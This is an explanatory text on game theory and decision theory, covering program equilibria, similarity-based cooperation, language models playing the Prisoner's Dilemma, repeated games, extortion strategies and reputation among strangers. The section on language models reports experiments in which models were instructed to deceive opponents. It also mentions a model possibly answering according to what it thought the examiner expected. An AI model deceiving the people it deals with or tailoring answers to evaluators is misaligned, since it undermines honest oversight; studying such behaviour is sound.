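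A single number measuring how much two programs differ can, if the measure is suitable, support every cooperative outcome that fully readable programs can. Some of these outcomes favor one player, but Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues show that under some natural conditions on the measure, the best equilibrium in games like this one is unique and gives both players the same payoff. Learning to reach that equilibrium is harder. When they started two learning programs at random points and trained each to respond to the other, the programs generally ended up defecting. Programs that had first learned to cooperate with copies and defect against random opponents found partly cooperative equilibria.

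A causal reasoner can submit a threshold of 1, because her choice affects the number that Carl's program receives. Her position is different if she is told, just before she moves, that Carl is 95% similar to her. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proposes an equilibrium for players who treat such similarity as a reason to act. Let β be Ruth's probability that Carl would change his move along with her. If both are giving, she gets 2 by continuing and expects 3(1 − β) from switching to keeping. If both are keeping, she gets 0 by continuing and expects 3β − 1 from switching to giving. Mutual giving is therefore the only equilibrium of this kind when β is above 1/3, and at β = 0 the definition reduces to Nash equilibrium. As Kundu and colleagues acknowledge, a causal reasoner who regards the similarity as mere correlation will keep regardless of β.

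### Language models as players

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can both write programs for such games and choose moves in them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) began by testing how well these models read strategic code. They showed twelve models 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The most accurate model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 88% of the programs when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and for 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

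They then had the model Kimi K2 write programs that received each other's code and played ten-round matches. After each match, the model could read its opponent's last program and write a new one. The researchers instructed some players simply to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The programs examined their opponents' code most in the first match and much less later, as simple programs that returned cooperation for cooperation took over in the dilemma. When the researchers used the payoffs to simulate evolution, a population of honest players and a population of deceptive ones were each stable.

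In these matches, programs could respond to earlier moves as well as to code. The matches show that a language model can write programs of the required kind, but not how often such programs would cooperate in a single round, where they could respond only to code.

Kundu and colleagues tested single encounters, using similarity scores instead of code. They told each of nine models that it was playing a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against an agent with a similarity score between 0% and 100%, and collected ten decisions per model at each score. When the researchers did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

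| Model | Cooperation as the similarity score rises |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | None at 0%, rising to full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Reaches 70% at a score of 80%, then falls to none |
| GPT-5.4 mini | None at any score |
| GPT-4o | Mixed at every score, rising slowly |

The models' written reasoning helps explain the differences. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other agent as a separate decision-maker that it could not influence, and defected as a causal reasoner would, even at a score of 100%. Other models treated the score as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice, and cooperated because they expected a higher payoff for themselves. They rarely mentioned the total payoff to both players.

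How such a model should choose also depends on what it expects the other agent to do when their choices do not match. Most models assumed that the other agent would then defect, which makes giving better news than keeping in the donation game at any score above 1/3. If the other agent would instead do the opposite of whatever the model did, giving would be better news only at scores above Lewis's threshold of 2/3.

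Cooperating because of a high score makes sense only if the score is evidence about the other agent's move. In some trials, the researchers told the models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma generally treated such scores as noise, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Cooperating because of a random score is a mistake under both evidential and causal decision theory. It also exposes the models to a different kind of exploitation, since a defector who could forge a high score would collect their gifts and return nothing. GPT-5.4 mini refuses to cooperate, so it misses out on the gains from mutual cooperation but can't be exploited this way.

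When similarity scores came from real comparisons, the same models could cooperate or not depending on how their similarity was measured. Kundu and colleagues told pairs of models, before they played, how often they agreed on questions of moral judgment, and the models achieved about 73% of the possible gain from cooperation. When the score was instead based on a very difficult academic exam, where their answers often differed, they achieved less than 2%. But when the models judged their similarity themselves from each other's exam answers and explanations, they rated it much higher and achieved 62%.

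Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues have also asked models directly about Newcomb's problem and similar problems. Some of their questions ask what causal or evidential decision theory recommends in a given case, and others ask what the model itself would do or endorse. Models that answered more of the first kind correctly tended to favour the evidential answer to the second kind.

The AI company Anthropic repeated the test on its own models and found the same pattern. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that agreement with evidential theory also rose when models spent more computation on their answers. But the test has no separate score for functional decision theory, which usually gives the same answers as evidential theory on these questions. In 102 transcripts, Mythos 5 explicitly worked out what functional theory or a close relative would recommend. In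 90 of these, it concluded that functional and evidential theory gave the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that functional theory gave the same answer as causal theory and a different one from evidential theory, and it chose the functional answer in 10.

One of the 12 questions was a version of the termite letter. An evidential reasoner pays in this problem, but Mythos 5 declined to. It recognised the problem, named the source paper and recalled that the paper recommends refusing, so its answer may partly reflect what it thought the examiner expected. Anthropic allows for that possibility and adds that no experts had checked what functional theory recommends on these questions. Anthropic also cites an argument that training could instead push models towards causal theory, because many training methods reinforce the actions that cause high reward.

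## Repeated play between the same two identifiable players

Two people who will meet again can respond to each other's past moves, even though they can't show each other their source code. Suppose Ruth and Carl play the donation game, moving at the same time, and after each round they play another with probability δ. Both remember every earlier round.

Ruth can't affect Carl's move in the present round, so it is part of the fixed background K. She may be able to affect his later moves, so for those K contains only his rule for responding to her, such as "give as long as Ruth has always given". If that is his rule, keeping saves her 1 now but loses her his future gifts. The causal formula includes this loss, so giving can have the higher expected utility. Carl only has to look at her past moves, not forecast anything, and Ruth doesn't need a contract or an honest face.

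### How likely another round has to be

The harshest rule of this kind is *grim trigger*. A player who follows it gives in every round until somebody keeps, and from then on always keeps. Let R be the payoff from mutual giving, T the payoff from keeping when the other gives, and P the payoff from mutual keeping. If Carl follows grim trigger and Ruth always gives, she expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

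If she keeps now, she gets T in this round and P in every later one, which comes to

T + δP/(1 − δ).

Giving is at least as good when

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the donation game, T is b, R is b − c and P is 0, so the condition is δ ≥ c/b, or 1/3 in the running example. At δ = 1/3 the players expect only 1.5 rounds in total, so even a brief relationship can be enough. Always giving is worth 4 at δ = 0.5 and 20 at δ = 0.9, while keeping is worth 3 in both cases.

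Carl's threat to stop giving is credible even though he has not bound himself to it. After a breach he expects Ruth to keep forever, so his best reply is to keep too. Withholding a gift leaves the punisher 1 better off, whereas retaliating in the earlier deterrence case left Ruth 1 worse off.

The condition assumes that every round has the same stakes. At δ = 0.9, the later rounds of mutual giving are worth 18 to Ruth. If giving cost her 20 in one exceptional round, she would keep in that round and lose Carl's future cooperation. Carl can foresee this too, so he cannot rely on a long record of small favours in a large transaction.

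### Good and bad equilibria

Mutual giving is only one of many equilibria in the repeated game. If δ is close enough to 1, there is an equilibrium for every pair of average payoffs that the players can produce by some pattern of moves and that gives each player more than the other could hold them down to. This result is called the *folk theorem* because game theorists knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published a proof. In the donation game, Carl can hold Ruth down to 0 by always keeping, and she can do the same to him, so the theorem covers every pair the players can produce in which both average more than 0.

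Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose Ruth gives in every round and Carl gives only in every second round. She averages 0.5 per round and he averages 2.5. Ruth will put up with this if she expects Carl to stop giving altogether as soon as she objects.

Mutual keeping also remains an equilibrium, whatever δ is. If Carl will keep regardless of what Ruth does, giving costs her 1 and brings her nothing. What a causal reasoner should do therefore depends on what she expects of her partner. Let x be Ruth's probability that Carl follows grim trigger, and suppose that otherwise he always keeps. Then

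U(grim trigger) = 2x/(1 − δ) − (1 − x)

U(always keep) = 3x,

and grim trigger is better when

x > (1 − δ)/(2δ).

At δ = 1/3, she is only indifferent even if she is certain that Carl follows grim trigger. At δ = 0.5, she has to think it more likely than not that he does, and at δ = 0.9 a probability of 6% is enough.

### A last round that everyone can see

These calculations don't hold if the players know when the game will end. Suppose Ruth and Carl will play exactly ten rounds. Nothing follows the tenth, so both keep in it. They know this in the ninth round, so nothing they do there can affect the tenth, and they keep in the ninth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they keep in all ten, and each ends with 0 instead of 20.

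Reinhard Selten's *chain store paradox*, published in 1978, shows how strange the conclusion can be. A chain has branches in 20 towns and faces one potential competitor in each. The competitors decide in turn whether to enter. A competitor who stays out gets 1, and the chain gets 5 in that town. If a competitor enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0.

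In the last town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it would share. A price war in the 19th town could not change that, so the chain would share there too, and so on back to the first town. All 20 competitors therefore enter, and the chain earns 40. But if the chain were disposed to fight in the first 17 towns and the competitors believed this, those 17 would stay out and it would earn 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if the first ten entered and faced price wars before the next seven were deterred, it would earn 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41.

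The competitors exploit the chain just as the blackmailer exploits a victim he knows will pay. The chain has a long future and a public record, but neither helps while everyone is certain how it reasons and when the game ends. This is a strong assumption. If the chain fought in the first town, the second competitor would have seen something the argument rules out, and would have to decide how to interpret it.

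### A slight doubt about the other player

In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a small doubt about a player's type can restore cooperation for most of a long game, even when everyone knows which round is the last. One of their examples was a suspicion that the player follows *tit for tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move. The arithmetic is easier with grim trigger.

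Suppose Ruth and Carl will play exactly 100 rounds. Ruth is a causal reasoner, but Carl thinks there is a 5% chance that she follows grim trigger out of sheer habit. With n rounds left and no breach so far, he can plan to give until she first keeps. If she has the habit, he gets 2n. If she doesn't, the worst she can do is keep once while he gives, which costs him 1. The plan is worth at least

0.05 × 2n − 0.95 × 1.

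If he keeps now instead, he gets at most 3, because afterwards both keep until the end. The plan is better whenever 40 or more rounds are left.

Ruth can work this out too. If she keeps now, she gets 3 and then nothing. If Carl is sure to give again next round, she can get 2 by giving now and still get 3 by keeping next round, so she gives. Both therefore give for at least the first 60 rounds, and Ruth ends up with at least 120. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they would give for at least the first 960, because the length of the uncertain period depends on Carl's doubt and not on the length of the game.

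If Carl had been certain that Ruth was a causal reasoner, both would have got nothing. Ruth doesn't have to acquire the habit, because under the causal formula she should act as though she had it while that pays. Pretending is easier than becoming a constrained maximiser, who has to give even when she has nothing more to gain.

In two other 1982 papers, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, analyzed the chain store similarly. A competitor stays out if it thinks a price war is more likely than not. In Kreps and Wilson's model, with Selten's payoffs and n towns left, competitors stay out as long as they assign a probability above (1/2)ⁿ to the chain always fighting. A probability of 1% is enough to keep the first 14 of the 20 competitors out.

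Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved a more general result in 1989. A patient player faces a long series of opponents, each of whom plays once but knows what happened in earlier rounds. Suppose the opponents believe there is some chance, however small, that she is committed to the action she would most like to commit to publicly. If she is patient enough, she earns nearly as much as she would by making that commitment publicly.

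Retaliation can surprise opponents only so often. Suppose that each day a different stranger faces Carl's choice in the deterrence case. He attacks only if he thinks retaliation is less than 50% likely, and Ruth loses 6 if she retaliates against an attack and 5 if she doesn't. At first the strangers think there is a 1% chance that she always retaliates. Each time she retaliates, they see her do something they thought less than 50% likely, but which was certain if she always retaliates, so their estimate of that chance at least doubles. After six attacks it is at least 64%, and nobody attacks again. Ruth therefore loses at most 36 in total by always retaliating, while someone known never to retaliate loses 5 every day.

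This works only if opponents see how she behaves. When Carl moves first in the donation game, people who expect nothing in return give Ruth nothing, so nobody finds out whether she would have returned a gift.

### What people do when they meet again

In the laboratory, experimenters make the ending uncertain by deciding at random after each round whether a pair continues. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. They report estimates for one set of payoffs that, after rescaling, is the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1. The table gives the share of people who cooperate in the first round with a new partner, next to what Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan observed in 1978.

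| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan, observed | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Estimate, first partner | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Estimate, seventh partner | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Estimate, fifteenth partner | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to the continuation probability δ, but after playing with many partners, people respond strongly and in the direction the theory predicts. Cooperation falls with experience at δ = 0.105, which is below the threshold of 1/3, and rises at δ = 0.895. At δ = 0.5, where a player should give only if she thinks her partner is more likely than not to follow grim trigger, about half of the participants give, regardless of experience. Roth and Murnighan's participants played one repeated game in each condition, against a programmed opponent, so they had little chance to learn.

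Because repeated play can have many equilibria, players often fail to cooperate even when cooperation is one of them. By the fifteenth partner, first-round cooperation averaged 17% in experiments where it could not be an equilibrium and 53% where it could. It averaged only 63% in experiments where grim trigger was the better choice against a partner equally likely to follow it or always defect. Cooperation was very low in one experiment where it could have been an equilibrium but players lost a great deal by cooperating with a defector. The grim-trigger condition for equilibrium ignores that loss because it assumes that the partner will cooperate.

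People seem to learn from earlier partners what to expect of new ones. A participant whose last partner began by cooperating was 12 percentage points more likely to begin the next game by cooperating. Experimenters also asked participants for complete plans in a game where defecting was very tempting. At δ = 0.5, 53% chose always to defect, compared with 14% at 0.9 and 22% at 0.95. Across the experiments, always defecting, grim trigger and tit for tat accounted for most of what people did.

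A known ending also reduces cooperation, though less than backward induction implies. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found more cooperation in games that ended at random than in games of a fixed length. In fixed-length games, people typically cooperate for a while and stop near the end. This looks more like the doubt that Kreps and his co-authors described than like every player reasoning back from the last round.

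Conversation can help players settle on the better equilibrium. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cites experiments from 2023 in which a chat before play raised cooperation by 48 or 57 percentage points, depending on how much a cooperator lost to a defector. A causal reasoner's promise to give would be worthless in a single round. Before a repeated game, Carl can learn from her promise which of several equilibria she expects, and she has a reason to keep her word if he believes her.

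For language models the pattern is less regular. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) had models play a repeated trust game with continuation probabilities from 0.70 to 0.95. Most models earned their highest payoffs at about 0.925, where a match lasts 13 rounds on average, and a higher probability helped some models and hurt others. The theory allows this because a higher continuation probability makes more cooperative equilibria possible but doesn't determine which one the players reach.

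### Playing Newcomb's problem again and again

Suppose Newcomb's predictor plays repeatedly with Ruth, a causal reasoner, and refills the boxes before each round. What Ruth should do depends on how the predictor forecasts her choices.

The predictor might expect Ruth to repeat her last choice. Taking one box then costs Ruth $1,000 today and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box next time, if there is a next time. This is worth doing when δ × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000, so δ must be above 0.001, which is again c/b. In effect, the predictor is playing tit for tat. An onlooker would see a player who always takes one box and a predictor who is always right, although Ruth has followed causal decision theory throughout.

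If Ruth knows which round is the last, she takes both boxes in that round and collects $1,001,000. She still cooperates in the earlier rounds, because a predictor who only copies the past doesn't anticipate the last round. If the predictor instead went by the majority of Ruth's past choices, she could take both boxes in almost half the rounds and still find the million every time.

The answer changes if the predictor ignores the record and scans Ruth's brain before each round. Her choice today then has no effect on tomorrow's boxes, as long as it doesn't change her disposition. She takes both boxes every time and, with a 99% accurate predictor, averages $11,000 a round however long she plays. Trial and error wouldn't necessarily lead her to take one box either. A learner might usually take one box but occasionally try both, while the predictor responds only to her usual policy. Taking both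 pays $1,000 more, so she makes that her usual policy. The opaque box is then empty, and when she tries taking it alone she gets nothing, so she doesn't switch back.

Ruth could escape this if her choice today affected what the scanner will find tomorrow. Suppose she has taken one box for a year and knows that her first lapse would end the habit for good. Taking both boxes now would gain her $1,000 and cost her nearly $1 million in every later round, so by the causal formula she should take one. She will have the same reason to take one tomorrow. But always taking both boxes is just as stable, so she needs some way to start the habit of taking one. Spohn, in *Strategic Rationality*, argues that deliberation should in general compare the decision situations a person might face later, and he applies this to the iterated Newcomb problem and the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma.

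Schmidt-Petri (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem and Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemmas*, uses repetition to explain why people disagree about Newcomb's problem. Starting from Lewis's argument that the problem is a Prisoner's Dilemma, he concludes that one should take both boxes in a single game and one box if the game is repeated indefinitely. He thinks Nozick's story can be read either way, so one-boxers and two-boxers may each be giving the right answer to a different question.

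Nozick's wording gives this some support, because his being has often correctly predicted the chooser's own choices. But Nozick doesn't mention any future round that the present choice could influence. Mackie (1977), in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, describes a being with a perfect record of predicting the other people who have played so far. According to Neal, Mackie considered repeated play and thought it was not in the spirit of the problem. Neal rules it out by stipulating that participants have no motive to influence later forecasts. Roy Sorensen wrote about the iterated versions of both problems in 1985, twenty years before Schmidt-Petri, so the distinction was not new.

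Such clarifications have not ended the dispute, as they should have if the ambiguity were its source. Yudkowsky and Soares take one box even in a single game, and so do evidential theorists. Repetition alone also doesn't justify one-boxing, since a causal reasoner still has no reason to take one box if the predictor makes a new scan each time.

Hurley (1991), in *Newcomb's problem, prisoners' dilemma, and collective action*, explains the appeal of one-boxing without invoking repetition. She suggests that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma attracts people because the players together have the power to bring about an outcome they agree on. People naturally assume, without justification, that they share such a power with Newcomb's predictor. Schmidt-Petri may still be right about some people's first reaction, because most of our dealings with good judges of character are repeated. One could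 test this by asking one-boxers whether they would choose differently if they were certain they would never play again.

### What a record gives away

Repetition also gives Carl more data for predicting Ruth's choices. The rock-paper-scissors program described earlier beat people by finding patterns in play, and Carl could do the same when he repeatedly sells Ruth the Adversarial Offer's boxes. At the original prize and price, Ruth loses money on average if her past purchases let Carl predict her choices with accuracy above 2/3.

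If Ruth knows how Carl uses the record to predict her choices, she can exploit him. For example, if he always expects her to buy the same box as last time, she can buy the other one and make $2. She loses when he has noticed a pattern in her choices that she hasn't. She may also fail to use what she knows, like Armstrong's repeated loser, who treats each round as though it were the only one.

Another danger is that the blackmailer may return. If each payment of 10 in the earlier case leads to another demand with probability δ, paying costs Ruth an expected total of 10/(1 − δ). Refusing would cost her 100, so paying is more expensive only when δ is above 0.9. Below that, she pays the first demand and every later one.

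### Extortion by a fixed rule

A player using tit for tat rewards each gift in full, but a player can also reward a partner just enough to keep the gifts coming. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found a family of rules that do this, which they called *zero-determinant* strategies after the algebra behind them. A player who follows one gives with a probability that depends only on which of the four possible outcomes occurred in the last round. By choosing these four probabilities, the player can force a fixed relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does and however many rounds the other remembers.

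The donation game makes the idea easy to check. Suppose Carl gives with probability 0.6 after a round in which Ruth gave, and never after a round in which she kept. If Ruth gives in a fraction f of the rounds, Carl gives in 0.6f of them over the long run. Their averages are

Ruth: 3 × 0.6f − f = 0.8f

Carl: 3f − 0.6f = 2.4f.

Carl gets three times as much as Ruth, whatever f is, and both their payoffs are highest when she always gives. She gives up 1 with each gift and gets back 1.8 on average in the next round, so as a causal reasoner she gives every time if δ is above 1/1.8, or 5/9. She then averages 0.8 and Carl 2.4, compared with 2 each under tit for tat.

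| Carl's chance of giving after Ruth gives | Ruth's average if she always gives | Carl's average | Lowest δ at which she gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (tit for tat) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 0.42 |
| 60% | 0.8 | 2.4 | 0.56 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.83 |

The last column shows that a longer relationship lets Carl offer worse terms. At δ = 0.5 he could not go as low as 60%, because Ruth would stop giving.

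Carl can even fix Ruth's average payoff at 1, no matter how she plays. He does this by giving with probability 2/3 after she gives and 1/3 after she keeps. Each gift then lowers her payoff by 1 and raises her expected payoff in the next round by 1.

Press and Dyson simulated an opponent who repeatedly made small changes to his play, each of which raised his score. They used the most common payoffs in the literature (5, 3, 1 and 0) and an extortioner who aimed to gain five times as much as the opponent, relative to mutual defection. The opponent always ended up cooperating fully. He scored 1.59 and the extortioner scored 3.94, although each would have scored 3 if both had cooperated.

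An opponent who realises that an extortioner might change strategy may have a way out. The game then becomes an ultimatum game, in which the opponent can refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms. A causal reasoner can have good reason to do this in a repeated game, because refusing now may bring later benefits. Suppose Ruth expects 50 more rounds with Carl, an extortioner, and thinks that refusing to cooperate for five of them might persuade him to switch to tit for tat. She loses about 4 by refusing. If it works, she gains about 1.2 in each of the other 45 rounds, or 54 in total, so it is worth trying if she thinks the chance of success is more than about 7%.

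If Carl really can't change his rule, holding out only hurts Ruth, and an evidential reasoner who knew this would give in too. Press and Dyson say that an extortioner facing someone who merely adapts can go to lunch and leave her strategy running. Whether she should use such a strategy depends on who else does. If Ruth also adopts Carl's 60% rule, each gives only 60% as often as the other has been giving, so the gifts die out and both average 0. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything*, a 2012 reply to Press and Dyson, argues that extortioners who could recognise one another would have an advantage, but only until their opponents evolved to counteract the recognition.

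## Reputation among strangers, and what anonymity removes

Ruth may deal with thousands of people in her life, most of them only once. According to a common explanation mentioned in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, villagers are more courteous than city dwellers, and people tip better in local restaurants, because they expect to meet again. But a trader who never sees the same customer twice can also have a reason to be honest, if the next customer hears how she treated the last one. Biologists call this *indirect reciprocity*, where Ruth helps Carl and somebody else helps Ruth.

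### When a good record is worth a gift

Suppose the members of a large population play the donation game repeatedly, with a new partner each round. A player's record is good if she gave in the last round and bad if she kept. Everyone learns a partner's record with probability k, and gives unless the record turns out to be bad. If Ruth always gives, she averages b − c per round. If she always keeps, partners give to her only when they don't know her record, so she averages (1 − k)b. Giving is better when

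b − c > (1 − k)b, that is, when k > c/b.

In the running example, k must exceed 1/3 for givers to do better than keepers. At k = 0.5, a giver averages 2 and a keeper 1.5. At k = 0.2, a giver still averages 2, but a keeper averages 2.4. Nowak and Sigmund derived the general condition in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring* (1998). In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (2005), they compare it to a rule about altruism between relatives, which has the same form with genetic relatedness in place of k.

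A causal reasoner can apply this argument to each gift separately. Giving to Carl can't affect what Carl does in the same round, but it raises the probability that the next partner will give by k. If the probability of a next round is δ, the gift is worth making when δkb > c. At δ = 0.9, k has to be above 0.37. When everyone's record is known, k = 1 and the condition is δ > c/b, the same as for two players who keep meeting.

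### Refusing a known defector

Suppose Ruth learns that Carl kept in the last round. She is supposed to refuse him, but if she does, her own record becomes bad, and her next partner may refuse her. By refusing, she keeps 1 but loses δkb on average, as she would with any other partner. So whenever Ruth has a reason to give to people with good records, she has the same reason to give to Carl. If everyone reasons like this, nobody punishes defectors, so a good record brings no benefit.

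Evolutionary models have a similar problem. Where nearly everyone cooperates, people who give to everybody do as well as those who discriminate, so the number who give to everybody can grow by chance. At k = 0.5, once fewer than two thirds of the population discriminate, keepers do better than givers.

One solution is to consider whom a player refused. The table shows four ways to judge a player who had a good record before the round.

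| Rule | Gave to a good partner | Refused a good partner | Gave to a bad partner | Refused a bad partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under standing or judging, Ruth can refuse Carl without harming her own record, so she is better off by 1 if she refuses him. Nowak and Sigmund report that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined all 4,096 combinations of a rule for judging others and a rule for acting on the judgments. Only eight combinations both led to cooperation and resisted invasion by every other strategy. These eight, which include standing and judging but not scoring, all distinguish justified from unjustified refusals.

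These rules require a lot of information. To tell whether Ruth's refusal was justified, an observer must know Carl's record, which may depend on the record of the person Carl refused, and so on. If people form their opinions separately, one mistaken observation can make them disagree about who deserved to be refused. Gossip can lead them to agree, but it can also spread lies.

People in experiments don't seem to trust others to work this out. Nowak and Sigmund describe experiments in which players who had justifiably refused a defector gave more often in the next round, as if to repair their reputations. Players who could see full histories took longer to decide, but they made much the same choices as players who saw only their partner's score.

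An institution could track reputations by giving each player a label. Michihiro Kandori proved in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that with suitable labels a community can reach any outcome that benefits all its members. For example, a label can show how many more rounds others should refuse to cooperate with a player. A player who errs then returns to good standing after a fixed time, as long as someone keeps the labels accurate.

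### Cooperation without names

Kandori also showed that strangers can sustain cooperation without records. Players meet at random, never learn whom they are facing, and see only what happens in their own encounters. Each player gives until she or a partner keeps, and from then on she always keeps. If Ruth keeps once, her partner starts keeping, then so do his later partners, and eventually somebody who has never heard of Ruth keeps when he meets her.

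This is enough to give a causal reasoner a reason to cooperate, because her present act affects how future partners treat her even though nobody can trace it to her. But the effect takes time to reach her. The table gives approximate figures for the donation game, assuming Ruth continues to keep once she starts. In the last column, each player also keeps by mistake 1% of the time.

| Number of players | Rounds until half are keeping | δ needed to deter the first breach | Mistakes per round |
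|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0.68 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 7 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 13 | 0.92 | 100 |

The number of keepers roughly doubles each round at first, so the required patience rises only slowly with population size. Mistakes are a bigger problem. Among 100 players, somebody will probably keep by accident in the first round, and after a dozen rounds hardly anyone will be giving, which hurts innocent players as much as whoever made the mistake.

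A very patient player may also not carry out the threat, as Pei (2023) explains in *Lecture 16*. Suppose Ruth gives and her partner keeps, which she has never seen happen before. She may think almost everyone else is still giving. If she starts keeping, as the rule requires, she saves 1 a round but speeds up the collapse. If she is very patient, she would rather go on giving to delay it, so others cannot count on her to spread the punishment. Kandori's solution requires that players lose a lot by giving to a keeper, and the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows.

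Glenn Ellison found a better solution in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994). After each round, everyone sees the same random number, and if it is high enough, they all ignore past breaches and start giving again. The chance of an amnesty makes the collapse less harmful. Ellison showed that patient players can set this chance so that the threat of collapse still deters a first breach, but someone who has seen a breach no longer gains by not punishing it.

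He also showed that players can do without the random number. They treat their encounters as 17 separate games, playing the first in rounds 1, 18, 35 and so on, and the second in rounds 2, 19, 36 and so on. A breach in one game doesn't affect the others. If δ is 0.99, the chance of reaching the next round of the same game is 0.99¹⁷, or about 0.84, so players act in each game as less patient people would.

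With the random number, Ellison's equilibrium survives occasional mistakes if they are rare enough for the size of the population. It is less secure against people who always keep, because after an amnesty, a player who has met many of them may conclude that the population is full of them and see no point in giving again. In a population so large that someone errs in nearly every round, an amnesty hardly has time to help before the next error. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, cite a proof by Friedman that if the error rate is held fixed while the population grows, and only then reduced towards zero, the achievable level of cooperation is zero.

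Contagion is even harder to sustain in trade between buyers and sellers. A buyer cheated by one seller gains nothing by distrusting the next, who is probably honest, so she has no reason to spread the punishment. Deb and González-Díaz (2019) found an equilibrium that solves this problem by delaying the punishment. By the time cheated buyers are supposed to withdraw their trust, they expect so many sellers to be cheating that distrust is the better choice.

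### New names for old defectors

Records discourage defection only if people can't escape them. On the internet, a defector can often return under a new name in minutes. Friedman and Resnick mention a woman who told false stories of illness and abuse in an online support group. When members found her out, she joined other groups and did the same.

In their model, players meet at random, see the full record attached to each other's current name, and leave for good with probability α after each round. If names are permanent, people can trust newcomers and refuse anyone who misbehaved in the last round. If new names are free, Ruth can misbehave today and return tomorrow under a new name, and everyone will trust her as a newcomer.

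The remedy is to treat newcomers badly enough that a good old name is worth preserving. Under a rule that Friedman and Resnick call *paying your dues*, newcomers give to established players, who sometimes keep. Let z be the probability that an established player keeps when meeting a newcomer. In a large population, a player who throws away a good name loses, in the next round,

(1 − α)zb + αzc.

The first term is the gifts she misses when she meets established players, and the second is what she would have saved by taking dues from newcomers. She will still be playing with probability 1 − α, so the dues deter her if

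(1 − α)[(1 − α)zb + αzc] ≥ c.

In the running example with α = 0.1, z must be about 0.40. A newcomer then loses about 1.07 in expected gifts. Established players keep what they would have given, which offsets part of this loss. The net loss is about 0.71 per newcomer, compared with the 20 that each newcomer would expect from ten rounds of mutual giving.

The loss looks small, but people who have done nothing wrong bear it. Distrusting newcomers only after a round in which somebody defected works if nobody ever errs. In a large population, though, somebody errs in nearly every round, and Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium then does significantly better than paying dues.

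Dues can take other forms. People who trade cards by post for the game *Magic* expect the partner without a reputation to send first. A site could instead charge for each new name, but the same fee hurts poor users more. Suppose a dollar matters a hundred times as much to them as to rich users. A fee that takes 1 unit of payoff from a rich user, enough to cancel the gain from a breach, takes 100 from a poor user. That is five times what she could gain from ten rounds of cooperation, so she stays away.

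Friedman and Resnick propose names that each person can obtain only once. To see how this can protect privacy, imagine that Ruth writes her new name on a slip of paper and seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. She signs the outside with her real name. An agency checks that she has not applied before and signs the envelope, and the carbon paper copies its signature onto the slip. Ruth then removes the slip and uses it to show that her new name is her only one. The agency knows that she has a name but not which it is, and cryptography can do the same electronically. (She should wait before using it, or the agency could guess from the timing.)

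Other players can now refuse anyone who uses an ordinary, replaceable name. Choosing the permanent name is a precommitment, since it ties Ruth's later conduct to her. She can keep her real identity hidden and still have an incentive to protect her record. In *Esteem, Identifiability and the Internet* (2004), the philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit argue that people may care what others think of them even under a pseudonym, and that this desire for esteem still disciplines them online, although they can escape some disapproval by changing names.

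### Experiments with partners, strangers and records

In a 1993 study, James Andreoni and John Miller had participants play 200 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some kept the same partner for ten rounds at a time, and others got a new partner every round. People with lasting partners cooperated more, especially early in each set of ten. They cooperated even more when they knew there was a 50% chance that their partner was a computer playing tit for tat. This fits the idea that players build a reputation while it is useful. But some people who changed partners every round also cooperated, even though they had no reputation to build.

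John Duffy and Jack Ochs tested Kandori's theory in 2009, with a continuation probability of 0.9. Cooperation grew with experience among people in fixed pairs but did not become the norm among people matched at random, even when they had some information about their partners. Gabriele Camera and Marco Casari found more cooperation the same year, in groups of only four with a continuation probability of 0.95. Their participants often cooperated without knowing whom they were facing, and cooperated more when they could see each partner's identity and record. They also tended to punish selectively when they could, instead of turning against the whole group as contagion requires.

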